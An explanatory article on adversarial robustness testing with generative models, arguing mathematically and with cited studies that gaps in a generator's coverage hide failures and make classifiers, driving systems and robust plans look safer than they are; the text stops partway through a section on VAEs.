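# How gaps in a generative model's coverage hide failures from adversarial search

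## Searching for failures among the outputs of a generative model

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data, such as images, resembling its training data. Engineers use generative models to test another AI system by searching the models' outputs for realistic inputs on which the system makes a mistake. This search can only find inputs that the generative model can produce. If the model leaves out some kind of real input, the search misses any failures on that kind, and the system being tested looks more robust than it is.

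Suppose a company tests a driverless car's pedestrian detector on generated street scenes, and the generator never produces a person in a wheelchair. The search may cover millions of scenes, in all kinds of weather and light, and find no failures, but the detector could still miss most wheelchair users on real streets. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), which introduces a dataset of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, points out that these people are a small fraction of road users but more vulnerable than the rest. Widely used driving datasets such as KITTI and Cityscapes do not distinguish them from other pedestrians, so a developer who trains a generator on such data has no label for checking how often these people appear.

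The example is made up, but companies do test this way. Waymo (2026) announced a generative model that produces camera and lidar data for simulated drives. Waymo says the model can generate "virtually any scene", including a tornado or an elephant, because it is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo says it can depict situations that Waymo's own cars never recorded. That is a fair reason to expect a wide range of scenes, but the announcement includes no measurement of the range. The model may still generate very few wheelchairs, even if it can generate an elephant on request.

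### Adversarial examples and the choice of a set

The search for failures grew out of research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that an imperceptible change to a test image could switch a neural network's answer, and named such altered images "adversarial examples". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda, which the network labels correctly, and a copy that looks the same to a person, which it labels incorrectly. Random noise of the same size would rarely cause this error, so an algorithm has to pick the change.

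To pick it, a tester sets up an optimisation problem. Let f be the classifier, x the image and y its true label. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The tester looks for the change δ that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The constraint means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The images that satisfy it form a small "ball" around x, and the highest loss anywhere in the ball is the worst-case loss. The usual way to search for it is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method that adjusts the network's weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible.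 They describe the aim as a guarantee against any adversary, but this can only mean any adversary who changes no pixel by more than ε.

*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to A(x), the set of allowed modified versions of an input x. An input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies in A(x) and the classifier labels it differently from x. The pixel ball is one of many possible choices for A(x).

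The ball around an image x is a convenient choice, but it poorly represents how camera images change in practice. Around a street photograph, it contains a vast number of faintly speckled images that no camera would record, and it leaves out the same street an hour later, when a shadow has moved and thousands of pixels have changed by a lot. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) explain this mismatch geometrically in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. Real images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and they vary a lot along a few directions and negligibly along most others. The paper's method takes the 500 images in a dataset nearest to x, finds the directions in which those neighbours differ, and certifies that the classifier's output is stable over a region stretched along those directions.

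On a task of detecting smiles in photographs of celebrities, the standard method, which adds noise in every pixel direction, certified correct answers for 45% of test images at a noise scale of 0.5. Adding noise along the data's own directions raised this to 92%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the scale multiplies the neighbours' spread in the second method but applies to raw pixels in the standard one. The second method's certified region also has no extent in any direction in which the neighbours happen not to differ.

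In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that the same classifier can be fragile or fairly robust depending on which set of images is searched for failures. They wrote a program that draws curves and trained a classifier to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Because they had the program, they knew exactly which images were realistic and could recompute the true label after every change. The classifier got 98.75% of ordinary test images right. An attack that changed the pixels too slightly to spot easily cut that to 12.86%. When they instead attacked the program's settings, so that every image remained a genuine curve, the most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8%.

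Nobody has such a program for photographs of streets. A trained generative model takes its place.

### How a generative model produces an image

The generator, the part of the model that makes the output, turns a latent vector into an image. The latent vector is a list of numbers that a tester usually draws at random from a normal distribution. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of generative model as tools for testing classifiers. One of the models used 128 numbers to describe a photograph with about 150,000 pixel values. A small change to those numbers can alter pose, style or colour, whereas a small change to the pixels would only add speckle.

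A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. The generator makes images from random latent vectors. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. After training, the tester needs only the generator, which makes an image in a single pass. A basic GAN cannot recover the latent vector that would produce a given photograph. Finding that vector requires training an extra network or running a separate search, as Buzhinsky and colleagues describe.

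A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has a built-in encoder that compresses an image into a short latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector. Training balances faithful rebuilding against making the latent vectors, as a group, resemble draws from a simple distribution such as the normal, so a vector drawn at random from that distribution also decodes into a plausible image. The images tend to be lower in quality than a GAN's. When Maryam and colleagues used a VAE to rebuild 100 photographs of teddy bears, the classifier under test recognised 14 of the results.

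*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts diffusion models, which refine noise gradually and settle coarse structure before fine detail, with older models that map noise directly to data. During training, developers gradually add noise to real images and teach a network to remove it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt. The starting noise serves as the latent vector. In the comparison by Maryam and colleagues, this vector had 16,384 numbers. Each image took about two seconds to generate, nearly a hundred times as long as with the GAN, which matters when a search needs thousands of images.

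### The search, step by step

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) give a clear version of the procedure in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They worked with small images of letters, digits, clothing and faces, and trained a separate VAE-GAN hybrid for each class. Given a real image x with label y, the search runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns the image into a latent vector, z = enc(x).
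2. An optimiser looks for a change ζ to the latent vector that solves max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η. Here dec is the decoder, and Stutz and colleagues set η to 0.3. They also kept each of the ten numbers in z + ζ between −2 and 2, the range from which the decoder's training vectors came.
3. The decoder turns the altered vector into an image, x̃ = dec(z + ζ). The search stops as soon as the classifier gives this image a wrong label.
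4. The tester checks that the image still deserves its original label.

The formula is the pixel-ball objective with a decoder inserted. The optimiser can follow the gradient back through the classifier and then through the decoder, so it takes steps in the same way as before. The search set, meaning all the inputs the search can visit, now consists of the images dec(z + ζ) for every ζ that the limits allow. Loosening the limits enlarges this set, but no setting of η can add an image that the decoder cannot produce.

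The check in the last step matters because a move through latent space can turn a 5 into a real 6, and a classifier that then outputs "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y as an altered version x̃ that the classifier f gets wrong (f(x̃) ≠ y), even though y is still the most probable label under the true data distribution (p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′). Removing the tail of a handwritten 8 can produce such an example.

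The true distribution p is unknown, so the check has to use a substitute. Stutz and colleagues use class-specific decoders and assume that a decoder trained only on fives will generate only fives. Their own results cast some doubt on this assumption, since some of the generated letters were malformed and most of the faces were not very realistic.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, keep the label fixed in another way. They test a system that maps lanes and road edges from a car's cameras. Their search converts real street photographs into the latent space of a diffusion model and looks nearby for scenes that mislead the mapping system, with changes such as shadows or a wet surface. They condition the diffusion model on the true road layout throughout, so the correct map should stay the same.

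Maryam and colleagues instead had two people judge each image that fooled the classifier. They searched for these images with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It makes 25 variants of a starting latent vector, keeps the ten that most weaken the classifier's preference for the right answer, recombines and alters them, and repeats this for up to 250 rounds. With a diffusion model drawing handwritten digits, and the larger of two step sizes, 87 images fooled the classifier. Both judges accepted only 35 of them as digits, and only 12 still showed the intended digit. For photographs of pizza, 63 of 73 failures were valid. The raw count of failures can therefore be several times too high or nearly right, depending on how well the generator suits the data. A tester can catch these false alarms by looking at the images, but can't use this check to find failures on kinds of images the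 generator never made.

### Finding failures, estimating robustness and proving safety

The harm done by the missing images depends on the tester's goal. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish finding a failure, which they call falsification, from estimating the probability of failure. They treat formal verification, which means proving that a system is safe under all disturbances, as a third task outside their survey. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues also separates sampling-based methods from formal ones.

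Gaps in a generative model's coverage do the least harm when the goal is to find failures. One confirmed counterexample shows that the system can fail, however narrow the generator was. Wang and colleagues drew the main shapes from their generated scenes in chalk on a closed road, and the mapping system erred in the direction the search had predicted. The main worry is realism. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, names the balance between exposing failures and keeping scenarios plausible as the central challenge. Gaps in the generator cause the tester to miss some bugs that a better generator would have found, which becomes dangerous when a search returns nothing and someone takes that as evidence of safety. Corso and colleagues write that engineers may deem a system safe if no failure has turned up after "adequate exploration"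 of the possible disturbances, but a generator with gaps can make an exploration look adequate when it was not.

Coverage gaps are a bigger problem for an estimate of robustness, because it is a claim about the whole range of inputs. The simplest measure that Buzhinsky and colleagues propose is the probability that the classifier correctly labels an image generated from a randomly drawn class and latent vector. Other measures add random noise to the latent vector, or search for the worst change to it within a limit. None of them account for kinds of images that the generator cannot make. If such images are rare in reality, leaving them out may barely change an average, so a detector's estimated accuracy can be about right for pedestrians in general and badly wrong for those in wheelchairs.

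Proofs depend on the generator most heavily. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), researchers replace the camera with a generative model, called a surrogate, because there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a camera might deliver. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway. They trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, covering a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and joined its generator to the steering network. The combined network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and the two components of a latent vector. That is few enough for a verification tool to cover every combination within the chosen bounds,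 and the tool proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

For the images the generator can produce, this proof is stronger than any amount of sampling because it covers every one. But the guarantee fails for the actual aircraft if the controller steers wrongly on even one real view of the runway that the generator cannot produce. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "only as strong as the expressiveness of the generative model". One of the simplified generators they tried showed signs of mode collapse, the tendency to produce only a few kinds of output, so a valid proof over its images could still have covered very few views of the runway.

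## Why missing regions make a system look safer

The argument that gaps in a generator make a system look safer is mostly a matter of logic, but one premise, that generators leave things out, is empirical.

### The argument

Let R be the set of real inputs that the system may meet. Let ℓ(x) be the system's loss on an input x, scaled so that 0 is a correct answer and 1 is a complete failure. The tester would like to know the highest loss anywhere in R. Nobody can search R directly, so the tester looks for the highest loss in the search set S instead. Suppose for now that every generated input is realistic, so that S lies inside R. Then

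max{ℓ(x) : x in S} ≤ max{ℓ(x) : x in R}.

The worst input in S also belongs to R, so the maximum over R is at least as high. This is true for any classifier and any search algorithm, so improving either one can't change it. The two maxima are equal if S contains one of the worst real inputs, so a generator with gaps can still give the right answer by luck.

The premise that S omits part of R is empirical. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, discuss mode dropping, in which a generator almost never produces some modes (kinds) of the real data. They note that the designer of a GAN can't control which training examples the generator ignores, or how many. Large text-to-image models have gaps too. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, tested image classifiers on pictures from Google's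 Imagen model. They warn that a generator asked for a realistic photograph of a lawnmower might almost never show one falling out of the sky, although the ImageNet training set contains such a picture.

If the classifier's worst failures lie in the region the generator omits, the search will report a worst case that is too mild, and its results won't reveal the error. Suppose two pedestrian detectors give identical answers on every scene the generator can make, but one recognises wheelchair users and the other misses them all. If the generator never produces a wheelchair, the search will produce the same log for both detectors, and no statistic computed from that log can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the tester needs information from elsewhere, such as real photographs.

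### A rare input that the generator never makes

Suppose one rare kind of input makes up 1% of real data, and the classifier always fails on it and never fails on anything else. The generator can produce everything except this kind, so its recall, the share of real data it can produce, is 99%. That would look excellent on any metric researchers use to estimate recall. The classifier's true error rate is 1%, and its worst loss is 1 on real data but 0 on generated data.

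If a rare kind of image makes up 1% of real examples, a tester who collects 300 at random has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing it altogether. With 1,000 examples, the chance falls to about 0.004%. If the generative model never produces that kind of image, a tester who uses only generated examples will miss it however many they collect.

Testing on generated examples can also produce a misleadingly low limit on the failure rate. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the standard formula. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), which is never more than ln(1/δ)/n. With 300 real examples and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1%. With three million generated examples, it is about one in a million, ten thousand times lower than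 the true rate in this example. The arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies to the failure rate among examples produced the same way. Wiles and colleagues note that a probabilistic guarantee about real images is possible if the generator matches the true distribution of those images.

### Three reasons a search misses a region

In this example, the generator could not make the rare input at all. A search can also miss inputs that the generator can make, and the remedy depends on the cause.

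When the generator cannot produce an input that makes the system fail, no latent vector leads to that input or to anything close. A longer search only yields more of what the generator already makes. To find the failure, the tester has to retrain or replace the generator, or test on real examples of the missing kind.

**The generator can produce the failure condition, but only from outside the permitted latent range.** Testers restrict the range because latent vectors far from the centre tend to give unrealistic outputs. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Brenner, Khorramfar and colleagues, 2024) uses a VAE to generate difficult conditions for an electricity grid, and chooses the limit carefully. It encodes held-out historical records, measures how far each one lies from the centre of the latent space, and picks a radius large enough to include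 a chosen share of them, say 95%, with a stated level of confidence. At 95%, the limit can exclude up to 5% of real conditions by design. Searching longer inside the limit will not find them, although searching a larger radius might.

The procedure measures only where the encoder puts a record, not whether the decoder turns the latent vector back into something similar. The encoder might place a very unusual day near the centre, and the decoder might then return an ordinary one. The unusual day would count as covered, but the search could never reach it.

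**The generator can produce a failure within the limits, but the search does not find it.** In this case, more computation or a better algorithm helps. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, searched a fixed generator's latent space, inside a box around its centre, for images of one class that a classifier would mistake for a particular other class. They gave each method 650 queries per pair of classes. On handwritten digits, uniform random sampling found a failure for 26% of the pairs. SignHunter, an older attack, found one for every pair, so a tester who relied on random sampling would have wrongly passed the classifier on about three-quarters of them.

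Wiles and colleagues found a more extreme case. Their classifier mistook generated pictures of Persian cats for snow leopards about once in 450,000 images, and they generated 9.1 million images to collect 20 such mistakes. A tester who stopped at 100,000 would have had about an 80% chance of seeing none. Their automated search found that a green background made the mistake 14 times as likely. It missed snow, which made the mistake about five times as likely again. Imagen could draw a Persian cat walking in snow well, but the search never produced that description.

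A search that finds no failures can prove that none exist if it has looked closely enough everywhere. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out how close is enough for attacks on text, where the search paraphrases a financial sentence to try to change the sentiment a classifier assigns to it. They treat the paraphrases near a sentence as points in a small region, and assume that the classifier's internal representation changes roughly linearly there. If every point in the relevant region is within a tenth of the region's radius of a paraphrase the search has tried, a search that finds no failures certifies the classifier out to 80% of that radius.

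With random sampling, the number of candidates needed to cover the region grows roughly as (1/δ)^q, where δ is the spacing as a fraction of the radius and q is the number of dimensions. For a spacing of a tenth and ten latent numbers, as in the search by Stutz and colleagues, that is on the order of ten billion candidates. For 128 latent numbers it is 10^128, too many for any computer to try. A search that follows gradients can find failures with far less computation, but it doesn't cover the region, so finding no failures is much weaker evidence that there are none.

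### Unrealistic outputs

The subset inequality relied on every generated input being realistic. In practice, S includes some invalid images, which cause false alarms. Imagen, for example, once drew a slice of lemon without a visible salt shaker when asked for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side.

S therefore lacks some parts of R and includes parts that are not in R, so the maximum over S can be higher or lower than the maximum over R. False alarms and missed failures can occur in the same test. For example, a tester might report that a detector failed on 50 generated scenes, all of them impossible, without discovering that it misses every wheelchair user on real streets.

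The inequality still holds for the realistic part of S. After people discard the invalid failures, as Maryam and colleagues did with their digits, the worst remaining failure cannot be worse than the worst real one.

### When a nearby output is enough

A generator hardly ever reproduces a real photograph pixel for pixel. If we required exact matches, almost every real image would count as missing, and the argument would be too broad. A tester can reasonably reply that a close match is enough, because a classifier that handles the generated image should also handle the nearly identical real one. Two assumptions make this reply precise.

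- Every real input x has some generated input s in S at a distance of at most ε.
- The loss is L-Lipschitz, which means that it never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs: |ℓ(x) − ℓ(s)| ≤ L · d(x, s).

Now let x* be the real input with the highest loss, and let s* be a generated input within ε of it. Then

ℓ(x*) ≤ ℓ(s*) + L · d(x*, s*) ≤ max{ℓ(s) : s in S} + Lε.

The true worst case is at most the generated worst case plus Lε. Reem, Reich and De Pierro prove a general version for the maximum of a function over any two sets in *Stability of the optimal values under small perturbations of the constraint set* (2019). Their bound uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point in either set lies from the other set. A tester needs only the furthest that any real input lies from the generated set. Unrealistic outputs therefore do not invalidate the bound,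 although they can loosen it by raising the generated worst case.

An example with invented numbers shows when the bound is useful. Suppose the images are greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and ℓ is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the right label, so any answer with a loss below 0.5 is correct. Suppose every real image has a generated match that differs by 0.05 in a typical pixel. The straight-line distance between them is 0.05 × √784, so ε is 1.4. Suppose also that the worst loss in the generated set is 0.2.

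If L is 0.1, the true worst-case loss is at most 0.2 + 0.14 = 0.34, so a search over generated images alone is enough to show that no real image can fool the classifier. If L is 1, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

Values of L above 1 are common. If a change of length 0.5 can move the loss from 0.1 to 0.9, then L is at least 1.6. Adversarial examples are small changes of this kind, with a large effect on the loss. Larger images require a smaller L. For a photograph with 150,000 pixel values and the same typical error per pixel, ε is about 19, and L would have to be below about 0.015 to keep the worst case under 0.5. If the tester counts only right and wrong answers, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so no finite L exists.

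The first assumption is just as demanding, because it has to hold for every real input. Suppose that 99 of 100 real images lie at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest output, and one lies at a distance of 10. The average distance is only about 0.6, but the bound has to use 10. Even if L is 0.1, the bound then adds 1 to the loss, which makes it uninformative. A single poorly matched kind of input can therefore make the bound useless, and rare kinds are the most likely to be poorly matched. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, state a closeness condition for individual pairs of images, which they call the "necessary subset" property. A tester has to check any such condition against real data before relying on it.

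### Averages and worst cases

Gaps do much less damage to an average than to a maximum. Let m be the missing mass, the probability that a real input is one the generator cannot produce even approximately. Let A be the average loss on the inputs that the generator covers, and B the average loss on those it misses. The true average is

(1 − m)A + mB = A + m(B − A).

Both A and B lie between 0 and 1, so the true average differs from A by at most m. In the 1% example, a tester who reports an average error of zero is off by one percentage point.

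A small m does not limit how much the worst case can change. In the same example, the worst case goes from 0 to 1, and it would do so even if the rare kind made up one real input in a billion. The size of m determines how often the failure happens, which doesn't affect the maximum as long as the failure can happen at all.

Some measures of risk fall in between, such as the conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over the worst few per cent of cases. In the 1% example, the worst 5% of real inputs consist of the rare 1%, with a loss of 1, and another 4% with a loss of 0. Their average loss is 0.2, but the estimate from generated inputs is 0. Over the worst 1% alone, the true average is 1 and the estimate is still 0. A small gap in coverage therefore causes a larger error when the measure averages over a smaller share of the worst cases.

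The error in an average is guaranteed to be at most m only if the generator produces everything else in the right proportions, and real generators do not. Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate that one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue, but 9% of the generated crayfish pictures they checked by eye showed a blue one. They also compared one classifier's failure rates on generated images and on ImageNet test images.

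| Class | Failure rate on generated images | Failure rate on ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

If missing kinds were the only cause, Imagen would have to omit at least 16% of the Persian cat pictures in ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues suggest instead that the generator may make more "canonical and conservative" images, which would be easier to classify. Wrong labels and crowded photographs in ImageNet could also explain some of the gap. Whatever the causes, this classifier looked between 17 and 145 times more reliable on generated images than on ImageNet images, so an average is safer to rely on than a maximum only if the generator gets the common cases right.

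The tester can account for both missing kinds and wrong proportions by replacing m with the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. However, this distance is very hard to measure for images.

### The same problem in robust optimisation

Engineers and economists met this problem before anyone searched the outputs of a neural network. In robust optimisation, a planner chooses a decision that will hold up under the worst conditions in an uncertainty set U. A power company, for example, decides which plants and lines to build before it knows what demand will be. It picks the plan x that minimises

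c(x) + max{Q(x, ξ) : ξ in U},

where c(x) is the cost of building and Q(x, ξ) is the cost of meeting demand under conditions ξ. Shrinking U can only lower the maximum for each plan, so it can only lower the cost of the best one. If U leaves out conditions that really occur, the planner gets an optimistic figure, in the same way as a tester whose generator leaves out real inputs.

Planners have good reason to want a small set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) explains that a box containing the full range of every uncertain quantity guarantees that a constraint always holds, but all the quantities are unlikely to take their worst values together. Planning for that wastes money. Brenner and colleagues therefore build U from their VAE's outputs, and report total costs up to 8% lower than with a standard method when planning a power system. The saving is real if the smaller set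 leaves out only impossible conditions. Leaving out possible ones would also make the plan look cheaper, so a low predicted cost is no evidence that the set is right.

Optimising against the set adds another danger. A planner looks for the cheapest plan that survives everything in U, and one way to save money is to drop protection against whatever U omits. A developer who keeps adjusting a detector until it passes every generated test runs a similar risk. The changes may not help with the missing inputs, or may even make the detector worse on them, but the test score will improve either way.

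Chan and Mar (2015), in *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization*, prove a counterpart to the Lipschitz bound for linear problems. Under certain conditions, the optimal objective values for two uncertainty sets differ by at most a constant times the Hausdorff distance between the sets. A planner can calculate this constant from the problem, unlike the L of a large neural network.

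Distributionally robust optimisation, a related field, treats the probabilities themselves as uncertain. The planner prepares for the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set" of plausible ones (see the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). A common choice is every distribution P whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution Q is at most some radius ρ. For a list of possible events, the divergence is the sum of P(ξ) log(P(ξ)/Q(ξ)). It is infinite if P gives any probability to an event that has zero probability under Q, so no finite radius admits such an event. If Q is the historical record, the worst case can only reweight things that have already happened. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) objects that this leaves out the extreme losses that planners most need to consider.

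Replacing the record with a generative model can help. Brenner and Amin (2026), in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, fit a model to the record and centre the ambiguity set on that model. The planner can then prepare for a surge in demand during a supplier's outage, even if the two have never coincided. In their experiments, this lowered costs when conditions changed, provided the record was short and the model had learned structure that carried over to new cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) varies the generative model itself, within a limit on how badly it may reconstruct the data. The aim is to reach cases outside the original distribution's support, the region where it places its probability.

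A generator may cover many more cases than a small collection of real examples, which is a good reason to use one. But the worst case is still limited to what the model, or its permitted variations, can produce. Brenner and Amin therefore let the sampler reach at least as far into the tail as the worst case they plan for. Reaching too far only wastes computation, but later reweighting cannot restore a scenario that the sampler left out.

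## Why GANs and VAEs leave out parts of the data

Training adjusts a generative model to reduce a loss, and some losses penalise a missing mode far more than others. The usual GAN loss penalises the omission of a rare mode very little. The VAE loss penalises it heavily, but a VAE can offset part of the penalty with random noise, which an adversarial search doesn't use. Both types of model also have trouble with data that come in separate pieces.

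### What it costs to drop a rare mode

In the earlier example, a rare kind of input makes up 1% of the real data distribution, P. A generator could omit the rare kind entirely but reproduce everything else in the right proportions, giving a distribution Q. A divergence measures how different two distributions are, and it is zero only if they are the same. Different divergences penalize this omission by different amounts.

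Planners define ambiguity sets with the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q). It is infinite here because the rare kind has probability 0.01 under P and zero under Q.

The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)).

Here the rare kind contributes nothing, because its term is multiplied by Q, which is zero. Every other input is 1/0.99 times as likely under Q as under P, so the total is log(1/0.99), or about 0.010 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

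The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The average gives the rare kind a probability of 0.005 and everything else 0.995. The first KL term is 0.99 log(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.005), or about 0.0019. The second is log(1/0.995), or about 0.0050. Half their sum is about 0.0035 nats, compared with a maximum possible value of log 2, or about 0.69.

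A generator with the opposite fault covers all the real data, but 1% of its outputs are unlike anything real.

| Divergence | Generator drops 1% of real data | 1% of outputs are unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

A model that minimises forward KL will therefore tend to cover all the data but produce some unrealistic outputs, while one that minimises reverse KL will tend to leave out some of the data but produce fewer unrealistic outputs. Under reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, the penalty for leaving out a kind of input is also roughly proportional to how common that kind is. Omitting a kind that makes up one input in a million adds only about 0.00000035 nats to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, even though a failure on that kind is as bad for worst-case performance as a failure on a common one.

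The infinite penalty under forward KL applies only if Q is exactly zero, so it protects less than it seems to. If the generator produces the rare kind once in a million outputs when it should produce it once in a hundred, the forward KL is only about 0.08 nats.

### Why a GAN can drop modes cheaply

A GAN's generator G and discriminator D compete over one objective:

min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

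The first average is over real images x and the second is over latent vectors z. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) goes through the standard analysis, in which the best possible discriminator gives each image the score P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)) and the generator trained against it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Most developers use a variant of the objective that gives the generator stronger feedback early in training. Li and Malik explain that this variant minimises the reverse KL divergence minus a bounded quantity. Under either version, dropping the 1% mode adds a hundredth of a nat or less to the generator's loss.

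The penalty is so small because the generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for images it makes. In the example, the best discriminator gives every real image of the rare kind a score of 1, since only real images are of that kind, but the generator makes no such images. Its own images score 0.99/1.99, or 0.497, where a perfect generator's would score 0.5. This slightly lower score, on images of other kinds, is the only training signal the generator gets from the omission.

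With unlimited capacity and perfect training, a generator would match the data even if the penalty for leaving out data were small, because each divergence reaches zero only when the generator's distribution equals the data's. The small penalty matters when capacity or training falls short, because a generator can then reduce its loss more by improving common images than by learning rare ones.

Li and Malik also warn that these results about divergences assume an infinitely powerful discriminator and access to the true data distribution. The arithmetic above therefore describes an idealised GAN. Real GANs have discriminators of limited size and train on a finite set of examples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a finite set and any continuous distribution is always log 2, so in that setting it can't be used to distinguish a good generator from a bad one.

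### What a limited discriminator can miss

Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect a large loss of variety. Suppose the discriminator has N parameters, and the generator produces only the images in a random sample of real ones, each equally often. If the sample contains roughly N/ε² images (ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor), then with high probability no discriminator of that size can achieve an objective more than ε above the value for random guessing.

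The proof relies on the fact that discriminators with N parameters can differ meaningfully in only a limited number of ways, so a large enough sample will give nearly the same average scores as the full distribution for all of them at once. More training images don't help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

Rare modes are especially easy to miss. If a discriminator's scores lie between 0 and 1, dropping a mode that makes up 1% of the data can change its average score by at most 0.01, and by that much only if the discriminator perfectly separates that mode from everything else.

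The theorem shows that a generator with little variety could satisfy the objective, but not that training will produce one. Such a generator could also still produce many different images. For a discriminator with 10 million parameters and an ε of 0.1, N/ε² is a billion images, far more than most training sets contain. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a more optimistic result, that the distance a GAN minimises is zero only for identical distributions, as long as weighted combinations of the available discriminators can approximate any bounded continuous function. The two results are compatible because the distance between two very different distributions can be tiny but nonzero.

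Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test whether real GANs lack variety. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. In general, if there are n equally likely possibilities, duplicates become likely in a sample of about √n items. So if a sample of s generated images usually contains a duplicate, the generator is probably choosing from about s² distinct images or fewer.

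A continuous generator almost never produces exact duplicates, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch of generated images, and a person decides whether any of them show essentially the same picture. When trained on celebrity faces, DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, produced near-duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 images. This suggests it can generate at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in the training set. A mixture of three such GANs did no better. A GAN trained together with an encoder needed batches of 1,000 to produce near-duplicates that often, which suggests it can generate about a million distinct faces.

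Variety also differed between classes. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it took 500 generated images of aeroplanes to make a duplicate likely, but only 50 of cars. That suggests the GAN could produce about 2,500 distinct cars, although the dataset has 6,000 pictures of them. The duplicates weren't copies of training images, so the GAN lacked variety but hadn't simply memorised its data. In what they call a crude first test, Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator and found that the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion before levelling off, as the theory would suggest.

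The paper that proposed the birthday test notes a weakness in it. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and was otherwise hugely varied, a sample of 20 would probably contain a duplicate. That would still be a fault, but a different one from producing few distinct images. The difference matters for adversarial testing because an optimiser can steer towards latent vectors that random sampling would almost never hit. A duplicate in 400 random faces is therefore a sign that the search set may be limited, but it doesn't measure the set or show which faces are missing.

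### Why a VAE's coverage doesn't protect a search

Researchers often say that VAEs cover the data better than GANs because VAE training aims to maximise likelihood, making the training examples as probable as possible under the model. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probability densities of its examples, so a near-zero density for one example greatly lowers the whole product. Maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the training data to the model. Li and Malik conclude that maximum likelihood effectively rules out mode dropping and guarantees "full recall". A VAE maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood, but the pressure to account for every example is similar.

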